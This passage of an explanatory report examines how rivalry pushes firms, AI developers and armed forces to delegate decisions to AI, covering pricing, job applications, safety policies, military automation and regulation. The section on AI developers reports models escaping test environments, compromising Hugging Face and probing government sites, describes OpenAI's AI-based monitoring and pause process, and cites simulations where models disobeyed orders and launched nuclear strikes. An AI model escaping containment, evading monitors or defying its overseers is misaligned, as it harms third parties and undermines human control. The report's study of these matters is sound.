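These studies each cover one product or website. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole American economy, identifying firms that advertised pricing jobs that involved AI skills. Between 2010 and 2024, such jobs grew more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs, though they peaked at only 1.5%. Over the same period, pricing jobs fell by about 40% as a share of all jobs, which may mean that software replaced some of the people who set prices.

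Firms that adopted AI pricing grew faster in sales and employment and increased their markups (their prices relative to their costs). These are correlations, and larger, more productive firms were more likely to adopt. A higher markup also doesn't show that customers were worse off. In the insurers' Cournot game, delegation raised the margin on each policy from 20 to 24 while the price fell from 60 to 52. The German study is more informative about consumers because it measured the price at the pump separately from the wholesale price.

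### Job applications written with AI

Job applicants compete for a nearly fixed number of jobs, since an employer with one vacancy usually hires one person however good the cover letters are. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened when AI made those letters easy to write, using data from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short contracts. An employer there receives around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

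Writing a cover letter tailored to a job used to take skill and effort, so employers treated such letters as evidence of ability and paid more for workers who sent them. *The Economics of AI-Generated Applications* (Westover, 2025) reports that a tailored letter helped an applicant as much as lowering their bid by $26. *Making talk cheap* (Stehlík, 2025) reports that this premium disappeared after AI writing tools spread.

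Capable workers who could once prove themselves in writing will probably lose out, as will the employers who now fail to find them. The Prompt Index's *When Proposals Lose Their Edge* describes Galdin and Silbert's model of who gets hired when writing takes much less effort. In the model, the most able fifth of workers get fewer jobs and the least able fifth get more. This result is simulated, whereas the disappearance of the premium was observed in employers' actual choices.

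Individual applicants nevertheless had good reason to use AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares how outcomes changed for workers with and without access to an AI letter-writing tool after the same website introduced it. Access made letters better tailored and increased the chance of a reply from the employer, and the letters of weaker writers improved most. But if employers don't hire more people as a result, much of an applicant's gain comes from getting work that would have gone to someone else.

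Job applications look like a contest, as trading does, but AI reduces the time each application takes, whereas traders spend more and more on speed. Even before AI, application letters were a rat race of the kind Akerlof analysed. If 60 people each spent five minutes on a letter for one job, they spent five hours in total, and 59 of them got nothing for it. AI saves most of that time but also destroys the information that the effort produced. Whether the saving outweighs the loss depends on how much a bad hire costs.

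The pressure to use AI may also weaken as more applicants use it. Once employers stop rewarding tailored letters, an applicant gains little by sending one, whether a person or AI wrote it. *Labor market signals* (2026) even found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. In that case, others' delegation increases the reward for not delegating, provided that recruiters can tell which letters people wrote. The same study found that AI improved applicants' letters without bringing them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

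AI could also make applications more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview by empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill explains that AI can make everyone's pitch look alike or make differences in skill easier to see, depending on the circumstances. If the best programmers are also the best at using AI, their applications may stand out more than before.

### Productivity and jobs in ordinary firms

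The evidence so far suggests that, for most businesses, adopting AI is more a way to cut costs than a contest with rivals. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in European firms without reducing their employment in the short run. Workers at adopting firms also earned higher wages. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium and large firms and depended partly on spending on software, data and training.

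More productive firms may be more likely to buy AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms, which can't depend on how well one European firm is run. This method would still give misleading results if something other than AI was raising productivity in the same industries in both Europe and the United States.

A Bank of Italy study by Tiziano Ropele and Alex Tagliabracci, *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, links survey answers from firms with at least 50 employees to their accounts and payroll records. AI adoption increased productivity and profits. Total employment didn't change detectably, but adopters employed more white-collar workers and fewer blue-collar ones. If AI were replacing people who review and decide, the losses would most likely show up in white-collar jobs, which grew instead. However,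 the survey dates from 2024, and its question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so a firm that had only moved its files to an online server could have answered yes.

The rise in profits also doesn't show what firms will earn when nearly all of them use AI. In the Cournot game, delegation made Alder richer only until Birch delegated too. Only 11% of the Italian firms had adopted AI, so most adopters probably still had an advantage over their competitors.

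Data on whole industries are a better guide to what happens to adopters' rivals. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses job adverts to measure AI use in American industries. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where AI hiring grew faster also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales. This relationship no longer held from 2019 to 2025.

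Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which each firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can use AI:

1. At first, only large firms find the fixed cost worth paying.
2. As AI gets cheaper, these firms lower their costs and take sales from smaller ones.
3. When AI becomes cheap enough, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those sales back.

In Firooz and colleagues' model, with values chosen to match the American economy, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put current American adoption at around 18%, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. The data only partly support this, because the link between AI and concentration has disappeared but hasn't reversed. The data also cover only publicly traded firms, so a small insurer like Birch wouldn't appear in them.

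Markups continued to rise with AI use in both periods. In the model, AI lowers adopters' costs, but they pass only part of the saving on to customers. Even so, Firooz and colleagues find that a subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue would maximize total welfare. This suggests that adoption is slightly too low, but the model omits the wages lost in the layoff trap and the cost of unchecked errors.

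### What comparisons between firms miss

Pressure on rivals can distort estimates of AI's effect. Economists often measure this effect by comparing how adopters and non-adopters change over time, as Ropele and Tagliabracci did. This works only if the adopters don't affect the firms they are compared with. In the Cournot game, Alder's delegation raises its sales from 20 policies to 28 and reduces Birch's from 20 to 16. A comparison of the two would put the effect at 12 policies, although Alder gained only 8 and the whole market grew by only 4. Because the comparison adds Birch's loss to Alder's gain, it overstates Alder's gain by more when the pressure on Birch is stronger.

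This bias is probably modest in the Italian study, since few firms adopted and most of the others were not their direct competitors. It matters more for jobs, because a finding that adopters kept their staff does not cover the staff of firms that lost customers to them. Alder could move its claims reviewers to other work as it grows, while Birch lays off its own because it has fewer claims. A study of adopters would then find no job losses, even though delegation had caused some.

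Such comparisons also rarely show why one firm followed another, as with the two insurers that started using AI in the same spring. Assad and colleagues used head office decisions to estimate the software's effect on margins. They did not test whether one station's adoption made its neighbour more likely to adopt, so the complementarity describes what stations stood to gain and does not establish why they adopted.

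Their comparison of markets with no adopters, some adopters and only adopters is still the most useful model for studying delegation elsewhere, because it includes the rivals. A national insurer might automate its claims everywhere on the same date but have many competitors in some regions and few in others. Researchers could compare those regions before and after that date, recording the rivals' premiums, how many claims their employees still read, and how often a court or ombudsman overturned a refusal.

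## What AI developers, companies and armed forces say and do under pressure

Market data can show who gained and lost when firms automated, but they rarely show why one firm followed another. Some of the people who made these decisions have explained them in writing. Their explanations need careful handling, because "our rivals left us no choice" shifts the blame for an unpopular decision to others, and outsiders can seldom check it. Actions that disadvantage an organisation in some way are usually better evidence than its explanations.

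AI developers have left the fullest record of what they say and do under pressure. Much of it concerns how fast to build AI rather than how much to delegate to it, but the argument about rivals has the same form in both cases.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with promises to delay only under certain conditions.

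Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic is therefore claiming that pausing alone could harm the world as well as Anthropic.

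Whether that is true depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build a powerful system first. The careful one's system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the careless one's carries 3%, so the average risk is 2%. A pause would let the careful developer cut its risk to 0.5%.

- If the pause is short and raises the careless developer's chance of being first to 55%, the average risk falls to about 1.9%.
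- If it is long and raises that chance to 90%, the average risk rises to 2.75%.

With these invented numbers, a pause helps as long as the careless developer's chance stays below 60%. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended promise to stop than against stopping for a few weeks.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy when announcing it, and only part of one concerns rivals. First, tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous, so crossing a threshold didn't persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Its example was a standard of security against the most capable state hackers, which would be as difficult for a company with no competitors, since the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible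 and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It describes the cost of the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, as reasonable, although nobody had forced its competitors to match them. The February decision is therefore evidence of the effects Anthropic expected competition to have, but only weak evidence of any it had already had. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

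People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued over whether the original pledge was meant to hold if other developers refused to pause. One cited early descriptions of such commitments, which included delaying "if needed" and contained no exception for rivals.

Anthropic's account of its earlier policy also describes pressure towards restraint. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some developers introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this and calls it a "race to the top". The company has an interest in claiming credit, but the sequence at least suggests that firms can copy a rival's restraint.

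### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the February policy describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
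| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near this level can make such a case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless. If four developers are equally advanced and three are careful, the fourth's carelessness is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

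Suppose every developer made that promise and could observe the others. If all but one had strong safeguards, the last would have to catch up before going further, but if none had them, nobody would have to go first. Universal caution and universal carelessness would therefore both be stable, which makes this a coordination problem like the tipping examples. Anthropic is in effect saying that it would keep the promise if the others did, so it doesn't see itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

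The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report if it judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because others would create the danger anyway. The report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must both approve the report. Anthropic wrote these rules and can change them. It had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, although it kept an appendix of commitments about competitors.

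### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped work on its most capable models more than once in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its models escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next; in this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

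OpenAI's autumn pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the company expected to have to pause again. OpenAI also held back finished models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

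OpenAI stopped without waiting for an agreement with other developers, which is evidence against the strongest form of the argument about rivals, that a leading developer can't risk stopping on its own. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, though competition law may restrict such coordination.

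However, the September pause lasted less than two weeks and interrupted no sales. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says the pause applied only to internal development, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running. It also says that Anthropic, after escapes of its own, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, so OpenAI's closest rival had also slowed down. An insurer that suspended automated claims for two weeks would take a bigger commercial risk, because its customers would notice.

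OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes from test environments. Siddiqui mentions that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued warnings. Some experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) suspected a publicity exercise. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, said of the August measures in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. OpenAI could have had all these motives at once. The pauses show that a developer will stop for a while over a danger that could also harm the developer, but they don't show what it would do about a danger that fell mainly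 on other people.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for outside help to slow down. Condon reports that their heads had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by leading developers with government measures that change their incentives. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination failure would ask for such help, but so would established firms that wanted rules to burden newcomers. Anthropic's policy, however, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

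Shortly after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay there. Anthropic's appendix, by contrast, treats a clear lead as the situation in which a developer has room to slow down. If being ahead and being behind are both reasons to hurry, then rivalry justifies hurrying in every position, and citing it explains very little about why a particular actor hurried.

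### Software that supervises software

Within these companies, delegation is partly a matter of who watches the AI. A leading model can take far more actions than people could read, so OpenAI uses other AI systems to check them. In August, it described the process as follows:

1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time.
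2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI had automated part of the last step. Its system now alerts staff and pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. The company can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a job.

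This is full delegation, and it probably makes the arrangement safer, because a wrongly halted training run wastes computing time, while a model that stays online for another half hour can do damage. AI's speed was a reason to remove human approval for stopping, but people still have to approve a model's move from research to use by employees, and then to public release. Alder could similarly let software freeze suspicious automated refusals at once and have an employee decide whether to refuse the claim.

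OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer that skipped it could do about a fifth more of that work on the same chips. This is one of the few published figures relevant to the second step of the argument about displacement, that oversight costs more than it saves. However, it covers only supervision by AI, and human supervision of the same volume of work would cost far more. Monitoring puts a developer at a noticeable disadvantage, but one with better models or more chips could make up for it.

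Anthropic describes a similar plan for the time when AI can do most AI research. It would keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including misconduct by employees and by AI systems. It also warns that by then AI may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and that people should consider that the AI may have manipulated the evidence.

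### Combat faster than approval

The argument from speed is most direct in war. If a base detects a drone two kilometres away flying at 50 metres a second, the drone arrives in 40 seconds. An operator who takes ten seconds to check each target can approve four shots in that time, so a base facing 20 drones needs five operators. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers the same distance in two seconds, which is too fast for any number of operators, so the base has to let software fire or accept the hit.

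That reasoning doesn't extend to all military decisions. A commander who selects a building to strike tomorrow has hours to review an AI system's recommendation. Even at the base, someone can decide in advance when and where automatic fire is allowed, so people still exercise judgement over the defence as a whole, though not over each shot.

Where the argument does hold, it describes true strategic complementarity. If one side's software cuts the warning time from 40 seconds to two, the other side gains much more by removing approval than it did before. Alder's delegation had the opposite effect on Birch in the Cournot game. Nor do customers benefit from lower prices here. If both armies automate their attacks, each may end up no stronger relative to the other, with less time to correct a mistake. (Automated defences that only shoot down incoming missiles are a better case, since they protect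 people on one side without threatening those on the other.)

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command as increasingly essential to a country's strength. They argue that states compete because no higher authority protects them, and that voluntary pauses by industry can't change this. They count keeping meaningful human control over command systems that use AI among the problems that engineering alone won't solve, and they don't conclude that people should leave the decisions to machines.

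US military policy allows some delegation. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a system that defends a base automatically could comply.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes what armed forces are buying. Defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for finding and attacking a target. Several contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. The American military's plan for connecting its forces uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information "with increasing speed and autonomy", so that commanders can decide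 faster. The plan also includes connecting the nuclear command system to the same network. Most of this AI speeds up the work of preparing a decision, which a person still makes. The danger is that an officer who receives a new proposal every few seconds may end up approving all of them, as an insurer's reviewer might after their quota is tripled.

Experiments suggest what could go wrong if officers delegated decisions to AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models played the leaders of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of 12 newer models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Both studies used invented scenarios and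 models that are now old, so they don't show how often a current system would do the same in a real command centre. They do illustrate a harm that no price would reflect, because the people the missiles could hit have no part in the decision to automate.

### Talks about military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. The meetings work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Some researchers have proposed a ban on using such weapons without human control, an agreed scale of autonomy, and more openness about what countries plan to deploy.

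Enforcing a ban would be difficult because nobody can see from outside whether a person approves each shot. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a Cold War treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. Firms in the layoff trap had a similar problem, since they couldn't easily observe how much work a rival had automated.

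Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, since countries are still working out what they want from it. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding through openness without limiting what weapons countries may own. The agreement between Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers is closer to such a measure than to a limit on weapons. The older system of limits has weakened, and the last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.

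### The reasons companies give

Companies outside the AI industry rarely publish explanations as detailed as Anthropic's. In the European survey behind the experiment on domestic and foreign rivals, firms most often said they used AI to improve core processes. Firms under pressure from rivals could give the same answer. Birch's managers, for example, could truthfully say they want faster claims handling, even if they want it only because Alder's customers get answers in minutes.

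What a firm says about competitive pressure also depends on its audience. A manager who announces redundancies has good reason to blame competitors, but may tell investors that the new system was a bold choice. A researcher could compare what the firm told its staff, its shareholders and its regulator about the same change. If it mentioned competitors only to staff, it was probably using them as an excuse.

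Other firms' adoption of AI could put legal pressure on company directors. Directors owe their company a duty of care, which courts commonly describe as the care that a reasonably prudent person would take in a similar position. Once most insurers use AI to detect fraud, a shareholder could argue that an insurer's board was careless if it never considered doing so. This argument supports considering AI, but gives little support to removing human review. American courts generally defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so a board that studied automated claims handling and kept its human reviewers would be hard to sue successfully. A board that removed them without checking the error rate might face more legal risk. The argument could still influence directors who overestimate their legal risk, or whose lawyers advise them to do what everyone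 else does.

### How quickly organisations can change

Pressure from rivals also depends on what those rivals can do with AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI has effects. On this view, a better model makes Alder a threat to Birch only after Alder has rewritten its procedures, retrained its staff and settled who pays when the system is wrong.

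European firms' productivity gains from AI depended partly on spending on software, data and training. Armed forces may have the strongest reasons to hurry, yet Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Department of Defense develop a framework to guide its investments in connected command and measure their progress. OpenAI has the newest models before anyone else, but it delayed releases because it needed stronger safety evidence.

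Pressure to delegate can be strong even when change is slow. If Alder needs one year to reorganise and Birch needs three, Birch loses customers for two years, and it may hastily drop its reviewers to shorten that period. AI developers could change faster than other firms, since they build the tools themselves and have fewer old procedures to replace. The two views imply different timing. If capability sets the pace, firms should delegate more soon after each better model appears. If reorganisation sets the pace, a new model alone should change little, and delegation should rise when firms finish retraining their staff or agree with their insurers on who is liable for an AI system's mistakes.

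## Rules and agreements meant to relieve the pressure

AI developers have asked governments for rules that would also bind their rivals, and many parents would support a ban on AI in schoolwork. Whether such rules help depends on the kind of rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rule has to change what each actor gains by delegating, and it has to stay in force. In a coordination failure, it only has to shift enough actors once to pass the tipping point. If competition is passing savings on to customers without harming anyone else, it is best to have no rule.

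### What a remedy has to change

In the version of the first insurance example where each insurer earned 95 after both delegated, an insurer gained 30 by delegating first and 35 by following. A trade association could announce that both would do better with reviewers, and Alder and Birch could both believe it, but each would still delegate. A fine for delegating changes this only if it is large enough:

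- Below 30, both insurers still delegate.
- Between 30 and 35, neither delegates first, but neither goes back alone once both have delegated. The fine has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.
- Above 35, each insurer does better with reviewers whatever the other does.

A fine of 32 would therefore work only if the government introduced it before anyone delegated. (If each insurer earned only 80 when both delegated, a fine of 25 would stop the second insurer but not the first.) Like the automation tax in the layoff trap, the fine has to stay in place.

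A coordination failure takes less intervention to fix. In the model with many organisations, an organisation that keeps human review gets 10 − 8n, where n is the share that delegate, and one that delegates gets 6. If everyone has delegated, an organisation that returns to human review alone gets 2, so a tax of just over 4 on delegation would make returning the better choice. The government could drop the tax once more than half had returned. An announcement might even be enough without a tax, if organisations believed it and could all return together.

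Keeping the tax could do harm. Suppose AI improves until delegating yields 12, while human review yields 10. Every organisation would then be better off delegating, but a tax of 4.5 would leave it with only 7.5, so it would stay with human review.

In the insurers' Cournot game, customers gained more from delegation than the firms lost, so a rule that preserved human review would reduce total surplus by 204. Even when delegation harms outsiders, charging for the harm can work better than a ban. If each automated policy cost a public hospital 2 and the insurers had to compensate it, both insurers would still delegate, and total surplus would be 78 higher than if a ban had preserved human review. If the harm were 4.25 per policy, as in the earlier case, the charge alone would preserve human review.

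Regulators seldom know which of these situations they face. A temporary rule would give them some evidence, because organisations that had escaped a coordination failure would keep their reviewers after the rule expired. If they went back to delegating, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in ordinary competition, and the regulator would have to look at the effects on customers and outsiders to tell which. The evidence would be imperfect, since AI may have improved while the rule was in force, or firms may keep reviewers only because dismissing them is expensive.

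### A doctor for every refusal

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has set the same minimum standard for competing health insurers since January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care as medically unnecessary. RACmonitor's trade article *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* explains that AI may support this work but can't make the final decision when a plan denies, delays or modifies care.

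A minimum standard that binds every competitor suits a prisoner's dilemma. If a rule bound only Birch in the Cournot game, Birch would lose customers to Alder, and human reviewers would handle only 16 of the 44 policies sold. When the rule also binds Alder, Birch loses no customers by obeying it. Health plans mostly compete with others that sell in the same state, so a state law can cover many of their rivals.

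The law's supporters defended it on medical grounds. In a statement from the California Senate, Tanya Spirtos, the president of the California Medical Association, said AI should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion. The association represents doctors, who benefit from a rule that requires their involvement. If AI came to judge medical necessity more accurately than doctors do, the law could protect their jobs while preserving mistakes that AI would avoid.

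The law restricts automated refusals but not approvals, so insurers keep much of the saving from automation. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that insurers had denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in California the year before. If a plan receives 1,000 requests a day and would refuse a quarter of them, software can approve 750 within seconds while doctors read the other 250. The rule also discourages small refusals. If a doctor costs $180 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $30, so a plan would lose money by refusing a $25 test.

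But the plan can also shorten the review. Ten minutes for each of the 250 cases takes 42 hours of doctors' time a day, while one minute each takes about four. Either way, a patient sees that a doctor made the decision. Plans can still compete by hurrying their doctors, so a rule that a doctor must decide may leave most of the pressure on judgement in place.

RACmonitor says that healthcare providers felt the law's impact throughout 2025, but a trade article is weak evidence of how carefully doctors review cases. The denial rate wouldn't show this either. It could fall because public anger made insurers more generous, or stay the same because doctors agreed with the software. Better measures would be how often doctors reject a refusal that the software recommends and how often patients win on appeal. Still, if doctors rarely reject the software's refusals, it could be because the software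 is accurate or because the doctors aren't paying attention. Inspectors could find out which by planting errors among the cases, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest managers do.

### Europe's delayed oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. In most cases, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, so a company could still delegate individual decisions to software while an employee watches the overall pattern.

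High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. Alder's household claims would probably fall outside the list, so Article 14 would not help Birch.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* includes human oversight among the requirements that lawmakers agreed to postpone. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The new start date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into products. It says lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards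 and guidelines before the requirements applied.

Until then, there is no compliance with Article 14 to measure. The delay applies to all competitors, but a lender that hired overseers in time for August 2026 may pay them for 16 months before its rivals have to pay for theirs. If firms come to expect further delays, fewer will prepare early. This loss of credibility matters most in a coordination failure, where a believable date can lead firms to keep people in place because they expect others to do the same.

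The two laws also impose different kinds of cost. A doctor's review costs about the same per refusal at a small plan as at a large one. Documentation and risk management are closer to a fixed cost per AI system. If they cost $2 million, a firm with 20 million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while a firm with 200,000 pays $10. A rule meant to relieve the pressure on small competitors could therefore help drive them out of the market.

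### Taking the reward out of speed

In the contest for the employer's contract, two insurers spent 40 on AI systems to send faster quotes, and each still won half the time. The employer could prevent this spending by collecting quotes until Friday and opening them together. Neither insurer would have to promise restraint, because a faster quote would no longer have an advantage. The employer would have to wait, though, which matters if its staff are uninsured until Friday.

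Frequent batch auctions apply this idea to share trading. An exchange gathers orders over a very short interval and treats them as if they had arrived at the same moment. In the earlier example with five fast trading firms, news made an old quote worth £2 to whoever reached it first. With batch auctions:

1. The firm that posted the quote has until the end of the interval to cancel it.
2. If it doesn't, the other four firms' orders enter the same auction and compete on price.
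3. They bid against each other until the price reflects the news, so none of them can capture the £2.
4. Market makers no longer have to recover that £2 from investors through a wider spread.

An asymmetric speed bump is another option. The exchange briefly delays orders that would trade against a quote but lets firms cancel their own quotes immediately, so a market maker can withdraw an outdated quote before snipers trade against it.

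In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain why large exchanges haven't embraced such reforms. American exchanges charge an average trading fee of $0.0001 per share on each side of a trade, so an investor who buys 10,000 shares pays about $1. The exchanges make much more from selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned $675–790 million from these services in 2015 and $1.3–1.5 billion in 2022.

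In the model, an exchange that adopted batch auctions alone would attract the trading and could charge for saving investors the cost of sniping. But if other exchanges copied it, competition would push trading fees back to zero, and the exchanges could no longer sell speed advantages. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma in which their cooperation harms the public. Each would gain in the short run by switching to batch auctions, but they can all keep the old system because each expects the others to quickly copy any exchange that switches.

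As an invented example, suppose an exchange earns $10 million a year from selling speed. Discounted at 5% a year, that income is worth $200 million today. Switching to batch auctions would end that income but bring in $120 million a year until rivals copied the auctions. If rivals copied them after one year, the auction income would be worth about $114 million today, less than the $200 million lost. If rivals took two years, it would be worth about $223 million, and the switch would be worth making.

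The remedy here is to make defecting worthwhile for one exchange. Budish and colleagues accept that a government mandate would work, but they also propose smaller measures they call a "push". A regulator could forbid rivals to copy the new design for a limited time, and their rough calculation suggests that one or two years might be enough. It could also make approval cheaper and less risky for newcomers. One newcomer, the Investors Exchange, raised over $100 million before regulators approved it in 2016.

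They don't expect the new design to fail for lack of users. American rules require exchanges to respect better prices elsewhere, so investors can reach whichever exchange offers the best price without waiting for others to move there. This market therefore doesn't need a campaign to get traders to switch together, unlike the markets in the network models, where a better product may attract nobody because nobody else uses it.

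The Chicago Stock Exchange, a small exchange that earned little from selling speed, proposed an asymmetric speed bump in 2017. Larger exchanges opposed it, and the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. This fits the model, though a single case can't rule out other explanations. Investors could fund a batch-auction exchange themselves, but most lose too little to sniping to have much reason to organise.

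A push has costs too. A period of exclusivity is a temporary monopoly, and a regulator might grant it to a poor design.

### When AI developers agree to slow down

Competing firms can also agree on restraint, the remedy most suspect under competition law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

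The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers across the United States. They object to the companies replacing competition with an agreement, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Supporters of a slowdown could cite the same words as evidence that developers need one.

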